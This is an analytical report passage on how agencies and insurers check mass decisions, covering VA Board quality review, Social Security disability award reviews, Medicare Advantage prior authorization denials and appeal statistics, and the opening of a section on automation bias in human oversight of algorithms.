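A veteran who disagrees with a benefit decision by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which is also part of the VA. If the Board also refuses, the veteran can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the VA. Veterans have therefore already contested the cases that reach the Board, but the Board's quality review starts without anyone objecting to the Board's own decision.

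The Board created the program in 1998, when errors and repeated appeals were already a problem. Some 90 judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from Stanford University's economic policy institute, SIEPR. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied the program's work from 2003 to 2016. The program randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of the judges' draft decisions for review by full-time staff attorneys. An attorney read each draft for legal errors. If she found one, she wrote the judge a memorandum so that he could correct the draft before the veteran received it. Otherwise, the decision went out unchanged. The program's official goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce remands, the cases that the court sends back to the Board.

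This design had several advantages. The reviewers were specialists, and they worked at a stage when errors could be corrected without any loss to the veteran. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, conclude from management research that feedback generally works better while a decision is still in progress.

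### What the random draw revealed

Because the drafts were drawn at random, difficult files, weak claims and careless judges ended up in the reviewed and unreviewed groups in roughly equal proportions. With nearly 600,000 cases in the data, the differences left to chance are small. If the attorneys had chosen the drafts, they might have picked the hardest files, and veterans would then have appealed a larger share of the reviewed decisions than of the others, even if the review had improved every one of them. With a random draw, if veterans had appealed a smaller share of the reviewed decisions, or the court had sent a smaller share back, the review would have been the likely cause.

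Ho and colleagues found that attorney review of drafts had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. They describe their estimates as precise, so the result is not due to having too few cases to detect a difference. Two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, write in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that even when an attorney had declared a draft free of error, the veteran was about as likely to appeal as if nobody had reviewed it.

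The comparison measures how review changes the decision being reviewed, but it cannot show whether the program made judges more careful in general. Any draft could be selected for review, so if that possibility improved the judges' work, it improved the unreviewed decisions just as much. The comparison would likewise have missed any tendency among judges to rely on the reviewers, which section 4 suggested as one reason Indian trial judges keep imposing death sentences.

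Appeals and remands also miss errors in decisions that veterans do not appeal. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite another finding from the study, that errors were about as common among unappealed decisions as among all decisions. Unappealed decisions therefore contained errors, and the lack of an appeal was poor evidence that a decision was correct. The similar rates are unsurprising, since veterans leave most decisions unappealed and the two groups largely overlap.

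### Ninety-four per cent accuracy

The Board used the same reviews to calculate an accuracy rate, the share of sampled drafts in which the attorneys found no error. For over a decade it reported rates between 91 and 95 per cent. In 2018 the rate was 94 per cent, although the Board had raised its output from 52,661 decisions to 85,288 in one year. Ho and Marcus write that each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, often with thousands of pages of exhibits. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed," and said he was signing decisions he would once have refused to sign.

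The court sent back about 80 per cent of the Board decisions appealed to it over three fiscal years, Curda (2023) reported in *VA Disability Benefits*. She was testifying to a House subcommittee for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. This figure alone does not contradict the 94 per cent, because veterans probably appeal the worst decisions. Decisions that both the attorneys and the court examined are better evidence. Ho and Marcus report that the attorneys found defective reasoning in them only one-sixth as often as the court did. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court still reversed or sent back three-quarters.

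The Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, defended its record at the same hearing, published as the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024). Veterans appealed less than 8 per cent of the Board's decisions. When the court's judges ruled on the merits, they affirmed about 500 decisions a year and reversed only one or two dozen. Another 78 per cent of appeals went back to the Board without a judge seeing them, under agreements Arnold compared to legal settlements. Lawyers earned $45 million to $50 million a year in fees from these cases, he said, but relatively few veterans received more money.

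He has a point that a remand doesn't prove the decision was wrong. About three-quarters of the reasons for remands concern an inadequate explanation, and a badly explained refusal may still be correct. But court officials told GAO that when VA agrees to take a case back, it generally acknowledges a factual or legal error or a need for more information. VA's lawyers would have little reason to agree so often if the decisions were sound.

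The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. By Arnold's own account, the Board grants at least some relief in about a third of its decisions, and it sent nearly 60 per cent of cases under the older appeals system back to VA for more work. Many of the veterans who did not appeal had therefore won something or were still waiting for a final answer.

Arnold's figures also make the reported accuracy hard to believe. If veterans appeal 8 per cent of decisions and the court sends back 78 per cent of those, it returns about 6 of every 100 decisions the Board makes. The Board's attorneys had found errors in 6 per cent of drafts in 2018. By the court's standard, the true error rate could be that low only if the decisions that nobody appealed contained no errors. The subcommittee's chairman, Morgan Luttrell, went further, saying that the court had found only 5 per cent of the Board's denials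 on appeal legally correct in fiscal 2022.

### Why the reviews changed so little

The attorneys flagged too few drafts, and probably not the ones the court would have sent back. Suppose they flag 60 of 1,000 drafts, and the court would otherwise send back 62. If all 60 were among the 62, and the judges corrected them, the review would prevent nearly every remand. If the attorneys' objections were unrelated to the court's, only about four of the 62 would be among the flagged drafts. The finding of no appreciable effect fits the second case much better.

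Ho and colleagues blame the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. Each error an attorney flagged might help one veteran, but it lowered that rate, and such figures affect an agency's funding. The researchers concluded from the Board's internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by the same four researchers, argues that the Board used the program to reassure Congress "with the appearance of accuracy". Ho, Marcus and Ray add that an agency's standard of review can become more lenient without any formal change.

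One of the four, David Ames, used to run the Board's quality review office. He said its attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". His position gave him inside knowledge but also a personal stake in how people judge the program. The researchers' account doesn't depend on bad faith. When the people who find errors also produce the agency's grade, it is easier to pass a doubtful case than to flag it, and years of such choices can lower the standard without anyone deciding to.

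GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had earlier found that the Board was understating its accuracy. An accuracy rate depends heavily on what counts as an error, so a change in the rate is weak evidence of a change in accuracy unless the definition has stayed the same.

The lenient standard harmed the measurement of errors more than their correction. Attorneys who read one draft in twenty could correct at most about one error in twenty, however strict they were. The random draw was valuable mainly because the Board could have used it to learn how many of its decisions were wrong and why, but only if reviewers recognised the errors in the drafts they read. Section 7 covers experiments on how well individual reviewers recognise errors in automated outputs.

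### The audit and the Board's response

GAO's audit covered the years after the experiment, when the Board was sampling about 300 drafts a month out of roughly 100,000 decisions a year. Its attorneys looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable". When an attorney found a possible error, the team met to discuss it. They told the judge only if the chief and a majority of the attorneys agreed, and the judge could ignore their advice.

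In fiscal 2022 the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals system, or 8.1 per cent. From this GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions under the system contained errors, even by the Board's own standard. Nobody tracked whether judges ignored the attorneys' findings, and the Board could not say how many of the 144 flawed drafts its judges had corrected before veterans received them.

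The records behind the accuracy rate were also unreliable. One official calculated the rate, and nobody checked the calculation. The Board had lost the original error data for 2019 and 2020, and the data it reconstructed did not match the rates it had given GAO. Officials had not studied why the court sent so many decisions back. They told GAO that reducing remands was not their goal, although it had been an official goal of the program that Ho and colleagues studied.

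GAO made four recommendations, and the Board rejected one, which was to study how consistently its judges decide. The Board argued that judges must be independent and that different facts properly lead to different results. GAO replied that large differences might still show that a judge had misunderstood the law, and that training could then help.

The updated page for GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) lists the Board's changes. In December 2024 it adopted a written procedure that requires a second official to certify the calculation, and it renamed the accuracy rate a "quality assurance rate". Judges now have ten days to reply to each error memorandum and say whether they will make the correction, and the Board reports that most agree to. It also sends judges monthly reports on their decisions that the court has returned. GAO considers two of its recommendations fulfilled, but those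 on studying consistency and analysing the causes of errors were still open as of March 2025.

Asking judges for a reply is an improvement, because finding an error helps no one if the judge ignores it. But the Board counts what judges say they have done or will do, and none of the changes on GAO's list makes the definition of an error stricter. The court still returns about 80 per cent of the Board decisions it reviews, according to *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* by CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans.

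### Checking half of all disability awards

The Social Security Administration reviews decisions that claimants would almost never contest, because they won. State agencies decide most first claims for federal disability benefits. Federal law requires the administration to check at least half of the agencies' awards before payment starts, a process called pre-effectuation review. The rule covers disability insurance, which people earn through work, and adult awards of Supplemental Security Income, which is for people with little money.

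A federal reviewer examines the state's file. If the award looks deficient, she sends it back to the state agency, which may gather more evidence, correct a detail or change the award to a denial. The claimant can appeal a denial. The table gives the results from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal 2024 and its report for fiscal 2023.

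| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| State awards | 626,056 | 691,173 |
| Reviewed before payment | 317,921 | 354,496 |
| Returned to the state | 13,518 (4.3%) | 14,616 (4.1%) |
| Expected to become denials | 5,438 (1.7%) | 5,707 (1.6%) |
| Expected to remain denials after appeals | 3,086 (1.0%) | 3,143 (0.9%) |
| Estimated lifetime savings | $824 million | $919 million |
| Cost, including appeals | $68 million | $74 million |

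The percentages are shares of the awards reviewed. The savings and costs also include a few thousand reviews of decisions to continue existing benefits. Those reviews may change, because in March 2026 the administration announced that it would take over all medical reviews of existing benefits from the states, according to NTD's *Social Security Takes Full Control of Medical Disability Reviews to Speed Benefits* (2026).

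These reviews show that people can check very large numbers of decisions if each check is short. The direct cost in 2024 averaged about $170 a case, whereas a capital appeal in section 3 occupied a state's most senior judges. Each award that stays cancelled saves about $290,000 over the claimant's lifetime, so the reviews would cover their cost if one in 1,400 led to a lasting cancellation. The agency expects about one in 113. This fits the argument in section 2 that high stakes can justify review even when errors are rare.

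The savings are the agency's own estimates, and nobody rechecks the awards that reviewers approve, so the number of mistaken awards that reviewers miss is unknown. The reviewed awards may also differ from the rest. In 2024 the agency reviewed 72 per cent of awards that involved both benefits but only 44 per cent of those that involved disability insurance alone. It reported finding no deficiency in 98.3 per cent of favourable disability insurance decisions, even though reviewers sent back 4.4 per cent of the new awards as deficient. The previous year's report more accurately described a nearly identical figure as the share of decisions that were "supportable".

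The reviewers here also have the opposite incentive from those at the Board. An attorney who found an error at the Board made the agency look less accurate, while each award cancelled here adds to the savings that the agency reports to Congress. Because both agencies review their own system's decisions and publish the results, outsiders have reason to suspect that the Board reverses too few decisions and this agency too many.

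### Own-motion review and the Bellmon program

If the state agency refuses a claim, the claimant can eventually ask for a hearing before one of Social Security's administrative law judges. In 2018 about 1,500 of these judges disposed of more than 750,000 cases. The Appeals Council, Social Security's internal appeal body, can review a hearing decision on its own motion when the claimant has not appealed. According to Ho, Marcus and Ray, it draws some decisions at random and selects others by their issues or facts, and Social Security has 60 days from the decision to act. A claimant who wins at a hearing can therefore lose the award in a review she did not ask for.

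The council may not select decisions by judge or by hearing office. In the early 1980s, the agency used a similar kind of selection in the Bellmon reviews, named after Senator Henry Bellmon. These reviews at first targeted judges especially inclined to award benefits.

Ho, Marcus and Ray cite two judges in the same hearing office who had similar claimants but awarded benefits in 89 per cent and 19 per cent of their cases. At least one of them must have made many mistakes, but the rates don't show which judge did.

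Suppose that the generous judge and the strict judge each decide 100 cases, that 54 claimants in each group qualify, and that each judge errs in only one direction. The generous judge then makes 35 mistaken awards and the strict judge 35 mistaken denials. If reviewers check only the generous judge's decisions and correct every error, the total number of mistakes falls from 70 to 35, but all the remaining mistakes are denials. The judges' combined award rate, which had matched the 54 per cent of claimants who qualify, falls to 36.5 per cent. A generous judge who wants to avoid further reviews can also award fewer benefits, whether or not the claimants qualify.

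The judges' association sued. In 1984 a federal court criticised the agency's "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates" and suggested that the agency had used the program to reduce awards and not necessarily to improve decisions. The lawsuits and political opposition eventually ended the program.

The agency still studies particular judges, but through what it calls focused reviews, which examine decisions already made to assess the quality of a judge's work. This seems a better use of award rates, because a very high or low rate is a good reason to look more closely at a judge's understanding of the rules, but not to send only that judge's awards to someone who can cancel them.

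The agency has also used its reviews to improve its rules. By the early 2000s, it had learned that the reasons for sending cases back to judges hardly changed from year to year, and that doing so had little effect on how judges decided. Some persistent errors came from unclear policy, which the agency then clarified. Ho, Marcus and Ray write that this made decisions more consistent and accurate. Ray had been a senior official in the agency's appeals operation, so this is partly an insider's account, and no random comparison like the one at the Board supports it. Still, one clearer rule could plausibly prevent more errors than many separate corrections.

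### Checking awards but not denials

The criticism of the Bellmon reviews applies in a milder form to pre-effectuation review. It treats all state agencies alike but checks only favourable decisions, so a claimant loses benefits whenever a reviewer changes the outcome. No equivalent rule sends half of the denials to a federal reviewer who might turn them into awards. Even if every cancellation were correct, wrongful denials would make up a larger share of the remaining errors than before.

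The rule may also affect decisions that nobody reviews. State examiners know that federal reviewers are much more likely to check an award than a denial, so a denial is the safer choice in a doubtful case. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn more generally that officials may give more attention to the kinds of cases that reviewers sample most and less to the rest. The Social Security Administration expects feedback from the reviews to make examiners more thorough and accurate, though it doesn't include this effect in its savings. Greater accuracy and greater reluctance to award benefits would both reduce mistaken awards, and the agency's reports do not separate the two.

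The best defence of the rule is that claimants can already appeal against denials. Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that unequal rights of appeal leave favourable decisions almost unexamined. In its annual reports, the agency justifies the rule by citing its legal duty and the savings, and notes that people who lose an award can appeal too. The agency also runs an "in-line" quality review, in which regional staff select unfinished cases at random and check whether the evidence supports the draft decision. Because the selection is random, this review can find wrongful denials as well as mistaken awards.

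Many people who are wrongly denied benefits do not appeal, as section 1 described, which weakens this defence. Appeals correct mistaken denials only for people who can manage an appeal, while pre-effectuation review examines half of all awards regardless of the claimants' ability to appeal.

The agency expected 5,707 of the awards it reviewed in 2024 to become denials, but only 3,143 of them to remain denials after appeals. On that forecast, about 45 per cent of the people who lost an award would win it back. Some will win because they produce new evidence or their health gets worse, so a successful appeal does not always mean that the reviewer was wrong. But all of them have to go through an appeal to recover a benefit the state had already decided to give them. A claimant who qualifies but does not appeal goes without the benefit, and the agency counts the unpaid benefit as a saving.

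The same accounts make it hard to argue for reviewing denials. Cancelling a mistaken award saves the government about $290,000, while reversing a mistaken denial may commit it to spending a similar amount. Measured by federal savings, a review of denials would look worse the more errors it corrected. A fair comparison would have to include what the benefit is worth to a person who qualifies for it, and that value is in neither annual report.

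## Insurance records: denials that few people appeal

Medicare is the US public health insurance program, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed government payment per member. An insurer keeps what it does not spend on care, so it has a reason to refuse requests for care. Almost all of these plans require doctors and hospitals to get advance approval, called prior authorization, for expensive care such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

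Insurers use clinical staff and software, including artificial intelligence, to review these requests. The national figures do not separate human decisions from automated ones, so the denials in this section include both unless otherwise noted.

### Four million denials in a year

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in whole or in part, or 7.7 per cent of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials (about 470,000) to the insurer, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals (about 380,000) succeeded at least partly. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

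It is tempting to conclude that four denials in five are wrong. The bounds from section 2 show how little the appeals can establish. If every reversal corrected an error and every unappealed denial was correct, the share of wrong denials would be:

0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093

If every unappealed denial was wrong, it would be:

0.093 + (1 − 0.115) = 0.978

Between 9.3 and 97.8 per cent of the denials could therefore be wrong. If wrongly denied patients are at least as likely to appeal as other denied patients, the upper limit falls to 80.7 per cent. These figures cover only denials. The insurers also approved 48.7 million requests in full, and some of those approvals were probably mistakes that no patient would appeal.

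Even the lower limit depends on what counts as an error. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If the doctor supplied them on appeal, the insurer may have been right both to deny the request at first and to approve it later.

The contest rate varies greatly between insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 19.9 per cent of CVS's denials but only 1.6 per cent of Kaiser's. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may have less reason to contest its denials. About half of the Kaiser appeals succeeded, but the other 98.4 per cent of its denials were not appealed, so anything from about 0.8 to 99.2 per cent of all its denials could be wrong.

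Some patients give up on treatment instead of appealing. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, quotes a doctor whose patient needed a scan before a biopsy of a mass in her lung. The patient had worked up the courage to go, but learned when she arrived that her insurer had denied the scan. The doctor did not see her again for eight months.

### Why the 2025 figures do not show a decline

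Insurers in several public programs must now publish prior authorization figures each year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles the first set, for 2025, from the largest insurers. Those insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes) and 43 per cent in the federal marketplace for individual insurance.

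The Medicare Advantage figure for 2025 is not comparable with the much higher 2024 figure of 80.7 per cent. It covers six insurers with 69 per cent of enrolment and leaves out urgent requests. KFF also had to use an average of the insurers' percentages, weighted by enrolment, because the rules do not require insurers to publish the number of appeals.

Weighting by enrolment can change the overall reversal rate a good deal. Suppose two insurers have equal numbers of members. One decides 900 appeals and reverses 90 per cent of the denials, while the other decides 100 and reverses 40 per cent. Together they reverse 850 of 1,000 denials, or 85 per cent, but the average weighted by enrolment is 65 per cent. The real insurers differ in a similar way. In 2025 Centene reversed more than 90 per cent of its appealed denials and Kaiser reversed 40 per cent. Kaiser's members had appealed very few denials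 the year before.

Nobody can calculate the bounds for 2025 either without the number of appeals, which a few insurers publish voluntarily. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 denials of non-urgent requests and 152 decided appeals. The company overturned 147 denials on appeal and upheld five. If all the appeals concerned that year's denials, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 6 to 99.8 per cent.

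### Nursing-facility stays

National totals also combine cheap and expensive treatments. The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked separately at requests to move patients from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for short-term nursing or therapy. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 per cent of the requests, patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of those denials, and 95 per cent of the appeals succeeded.

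A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of care after a hospital stay. The table adds the bounds for each.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
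| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% to 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% to 77.0% |

Patients won nursing-facility appeals far more often than the other two kinds, but the ranges overlap so much that nursing-facility denials were not necessarily wrong more often. HHS OIG concludes only that insurers initially denied needed care to "some" patients, and that the high reversal rate raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed.

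AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspectors had ignored missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials, as Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Missing documents could explain many reversals, but UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its appealed nursing-facility denials. If paperwork was the main cause, UnitedHealth could have avoided most of these appeals by calling the hospital before issuing a denial.

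The delay matters even when the patient wins the appeal. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that appeal decisions took six days on average, and ten days or more in 17 per cent of cases, while the patient waited in hospital. Many members also pay a daily charge for a hospital stay.

### What is known about the algorithms

Much of the argument about these denials concerns naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group that also works for other insurers. It handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspectors' study and denied 14 per cent of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11 per cent, and other contractors denied 9 per cent. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

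LeadingAge, an association of care providers that has campaigned against these denials, states that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide requests and set the length of stays. It treats the 97 per cent as a measure of how often such tools are wrong, but the figure is the share of the contractor's appealed denials that were reversed, which is not an error rate. The inspectors' summary also does not attribute the figure to an algorithm.

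The reversal rate for naviHealth's denials is also not much higher than the rate for other denials. If patients appealed both equally often, the insurers must have reversed about 92 per cent of the other appealed denials to reach an overall rate of 95 per cent. Whatever made naviHealth's denials so easy to overturn was therefore not unique to naviHealth.

The evidence that automation affected the number of denials is firmer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) mentions a Senate investigation's findings on denial rates. The investigation also examined how UnitedHealthcare automated its reviews, and found that a company committee had approved an "auto authorization model" after learning that it made reviews faster and increased denials. Denials of nursing-facility stays then accelerated once naviHealth began managing this care. The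 increase does not establish how many of the additional denials were wrong.

The best-known figure, a 90 per cent error rate for naviHealth's program nH Predict, is an allegation from a lawsuit filed in 2023. The families of two deceased UnitedHealth members claimed that the insurer had used the program to override doctors' judgments, and they based the error rate on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. Even if the figure is accurate, it has the same limits as the inspectors' 97 per cent. Some laws now require a clinician to review such denials (section 9), but a signature does not show how much the clinician relied on the program.

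### A second review that nobody has to request

When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, even in part, it must automatically send the file to an independent reviewer, a company under contract to the government. *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, a guide from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes this requirement. The reviewer has 72 hours to decide an urgent request and 30 days for most other requests for advance approval. This is ex officio review, triggered by the insurer's second refusal, so a patient who has appealed once gets the second review without having to know that it exists.

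This rule does not help patients who never appeal, and 88.5 per cent of denials in 2024 were not appealed. It also does not apply when an insurer dismisses an appeal without deciding it. The patient then has to request a review within 65 days. Patients therefore still have to contest a decision once, despite the illness, confusion and discouragement described in Section 1.

Insurers reverse most of the denials they reconsider, but the independent reviewer reverses very few. MedPAC reports that in 2021 insurers reconsidered about 229,000 denials of advance approval. They reversed 80 per cent in full and 1 per cent in part, and upheld 18 per cent. In the same year the reviewer upheld 96 per cent of the about 50,000 denials it examined before treatment. The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments* counts 165,000 appeals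 of all kinds to the reviewer in 2022. Patients won 3 per cent of these overall, 6.3 per cent of those over emergency room visits and 1.7 per cent of those over medical equipment.

Insurers reported that they had refused about 43,000 requests at least in part on appeal in 2021, but the reviewer decided about 52,000. MedPAC explains that insurers and the reviewer classify cases differently, so it cannot trace a denial from one stage to the next. As a rough guide, if the reviewer reverses 4 per cent of the appealed denials that remain after the insurer's own reversals, the automatic step adds fewer than one reversal for every 100 appeals and fewer than one for every 1,000 denials.

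### Why the reviewer reverses so few denials

The reversal rate can drop from 80 per cent to 4 without the reviewer being lenient. Suppose that patients appeal 100 denials, of which 82 are wrong, and that the insurer corrects 81 of these. It sends the other 19 denials to the reviewer, and only one is wrong. A reviewer who made no mistakes would reverse about 5 per cent of those 19.

Insurers also have a reason to give in early. Medicare publishes star ratings of its plans, and one measure is how often the independent reviewer finds a denial reasonable. MedPAC notes that this measure carries the highest weight. An insurer with a doubtful denial may therefore do better to approve the treatment than risk having the reviewer overturn the denial, and KFF suggests that this could partly explain the 95 per cent reversal rate for nursing-facility stays. If so, the automatic step has most of its effect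 before a file reaches the reviewer, because it makes insurers take first appeals seriously. Insurers would then have reversed some denials they still thought were right, which is another reason not to read 80.7 per cent as an error rate.

The 2025 figures are a weak test of whether the prospect of outside medical review leads insurers to reverse more denials. Such review is automatic for upheld denials in Medicare Advantage but not in Medicaid managed care or the marketplace, and insurers reversed the largest share of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage. Centene, for instance, reversed more than 90 per cent there and only 54 per cent in the marketplace. KFF reports that the inspectors have also suggested automatic review as an explanation. But the markets cover different patients and treatments, and UnitedHealth reversed 81 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic review.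 The prospect of review probably matters, but it cannot be the only cause.

The reviewer, which works from the file the insurer sends, may also miss errors. FAH (2024), a hospital lobby group, complained to CMS that insurers were not properly forwarding appeals about out-of-network care and that the reviewer did not always apply Medicare's coverage criteria in full. Hospitals lose money when the reviewer upholds a denial, so their complaint needs independent support, but nobody has published a test of how many wrong denials the reviewer recognises.

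The share of denials that the reviewer reverses fell from 7.1 per cent in 2016 to 3.0 per cent in 2022. The Commonwealth Fund suggests that insurers may have become better at applying the rules. But the reviewer may instead have become less demanding, as may have happened with the Chinese death sentences in section 4.

### Denials drawn at random

A random sample of denials can narrow the range of 9.3 to 97.8 per cent that appeal records leave open. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes such a sample. The inspectors listed every denial that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019 and drew 250 denials of advance approval at random, whether or not anyone had appealed. They sampled separately from groups of insurers of different sizes and adjusted the estimates to account for this.

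Specialists in Medicare's rules checked each file. If the decision depended on medical need, a doctor read the records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the inspectors counted the treatment as necessary. The inspectors estimated that 13 per cent of the denials, about 1,631 of the 12,273 that week, were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. A simple random sample of 250 would give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

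One of the patients was a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who needed a walker, estimated to cost $112. The insurer refused because its internal criteria allowed only one such device every five years, and the patient had received a cane within that time. Medicare's rules had no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. In other cases, the insurer demanded documents that were already in the file.

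The inspectors found that about 13 of every 100 denials were wrong. Within three months, insurers had reversed 3 of those, mostly after appeals, and the other 10 were still in place. The insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that patients had appealed, so the remaining errors were probably ones that nobody had appealed.

According to KFF, people appealed 7.5 per cent of denials in 2019. If the ten remaining errors per 100 denials were all among the 92.5 that no one appealed, about 11 per cent of the unappealed denials were wrong. Applying that year's reversal rate on appeal, which was above 80 per cent, to the unappealed denials would have overestimated the errors among them about sevenfold.

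The same figures give some support to Shavell's argument in section 2 that people are more likely to complain when the decision against them is wrong. Roughly a quarter of the wrong denials were reversed, mostly on appeal, although people appealed only 7.5 per cent of all denials. People were therefore more likely to appeal wrong denials than correct ones, but about three-quarters of the wrong denials still went uncorrected. These proportions rest on only a handful of reversed cases in the sample, so they could easily be quite inaccurate.

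Some successful appeals probably involved no error by the inspectors' standard. In 2018 insurers denied 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or nearly 6 per cent. That is about twice the 3 per cent of denials that the inspectors found to be both wrong and reversed. The two figures cover somewhat different years and insurers, but new documents and concessions could account for the difference. A doctor who appeals can add evidence, whereas the inspectors judged each request on the records that the insurer supplied, after asking for any that were missing.

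The 13 per cent estimate is also open to challenge. CMS told the inspectors that insurers could use additional evidence-based clinical criteria that did not contradict Medicare's rules. The inspectors could not determine whether this allowed an insurer to require, for example, an X-ray before a CT scan, so CMS might have considered some of the denials they counted acceptable. In 2024 CMS barred insurers from refusing treatment on criteria absent from Medicare's own rules, where those rules fully cover the treatment, so the estimate cannot simply be applied to that year's 4.1 million denials. It is also an average over all treatments, and the rate for nursing-facility stays may be quite different.

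The inspectors also reviewed 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and estimated that 18 per cent of such refusals were wrong. Some of these were clearly automated errors. One insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physiotherapy provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer found the fault only when the inspectors asked for the file, which they had drawn at random. It paid the $108 claim and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

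CMS already samples denials in its yearly audits of insurers, but it does not calculate the share that were inappropriate. The inspectors recommended that CMS consider targeting treatments with a history of inappropriate denials. This would help auditors find more errors but would not produce an overall error rate. LeadingAge reports that the inspectors plan to examine a sample of case files on care after hospital stays. HHS OIG's work plan, *Medicare Advantage Organizations' Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care*, lists one further study in progress and an estimated completion date of fiscal 2028 for the series.

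## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong automated outputs

The Medicare Advantage inspectors in section 6 could consult specialists and doctors, but a rule requiring review of automated decisions often relies on one official who already has the machine's answer. The review corrects an error only if that official notices it.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, University of Michigan, journal version 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials were free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement (see section 9). Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require.

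The research Green cited found that people sometimes trusted algorithms too much and sometimes overrode them when they shouldn't have. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and typically made the outcome worse. The usual remedies did not help much. Explanations could increase people's trust in wrong advice, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Green also saw a contradiction in asking staff to find the mistakes of an algorithm that their agency adopted because it predicts better than they do.

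He left open how much design improvements could help, and proposed that before using an algorithm, agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works.

Some of the pessimism may come from who took part in the studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers paid to do tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did their own kind of work, and all four studies that found no bias were among these. Thirteen studies are too few to be conclusive, but they are a good reason to give more weight to experiments with trained people and realistic tasks.

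### How researchers measure automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an official approves a penalty that the software should not have proposed. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Reviewers who open only flagged files risk errors of omission.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used a simple measure in an experiment on parole decisions: how often people agreed with the machine. Agreement is hard to interpret because if the machine is right in 90 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 90 times. *What Is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a stricter measure, counting people who first gave their own answer and then switched to wrong advice, but this covers only errors of commission. A third method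 compares people who receive the machine's advice with similar people who work alone, which shows how many mistakes the advice causes and prevents.

### Debt claims that nobody contested

The experiment closest to ex officio review concerns debt cases in Los Angeles. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant does not respond, the court can grant a default judgment, which may lead to deductions from the defendant's wages. Only 6 per cent of defendants respond. Court staff must still check more than a dozen legal requirements in each request for a default judgment, and they spend about four minutes on each case.

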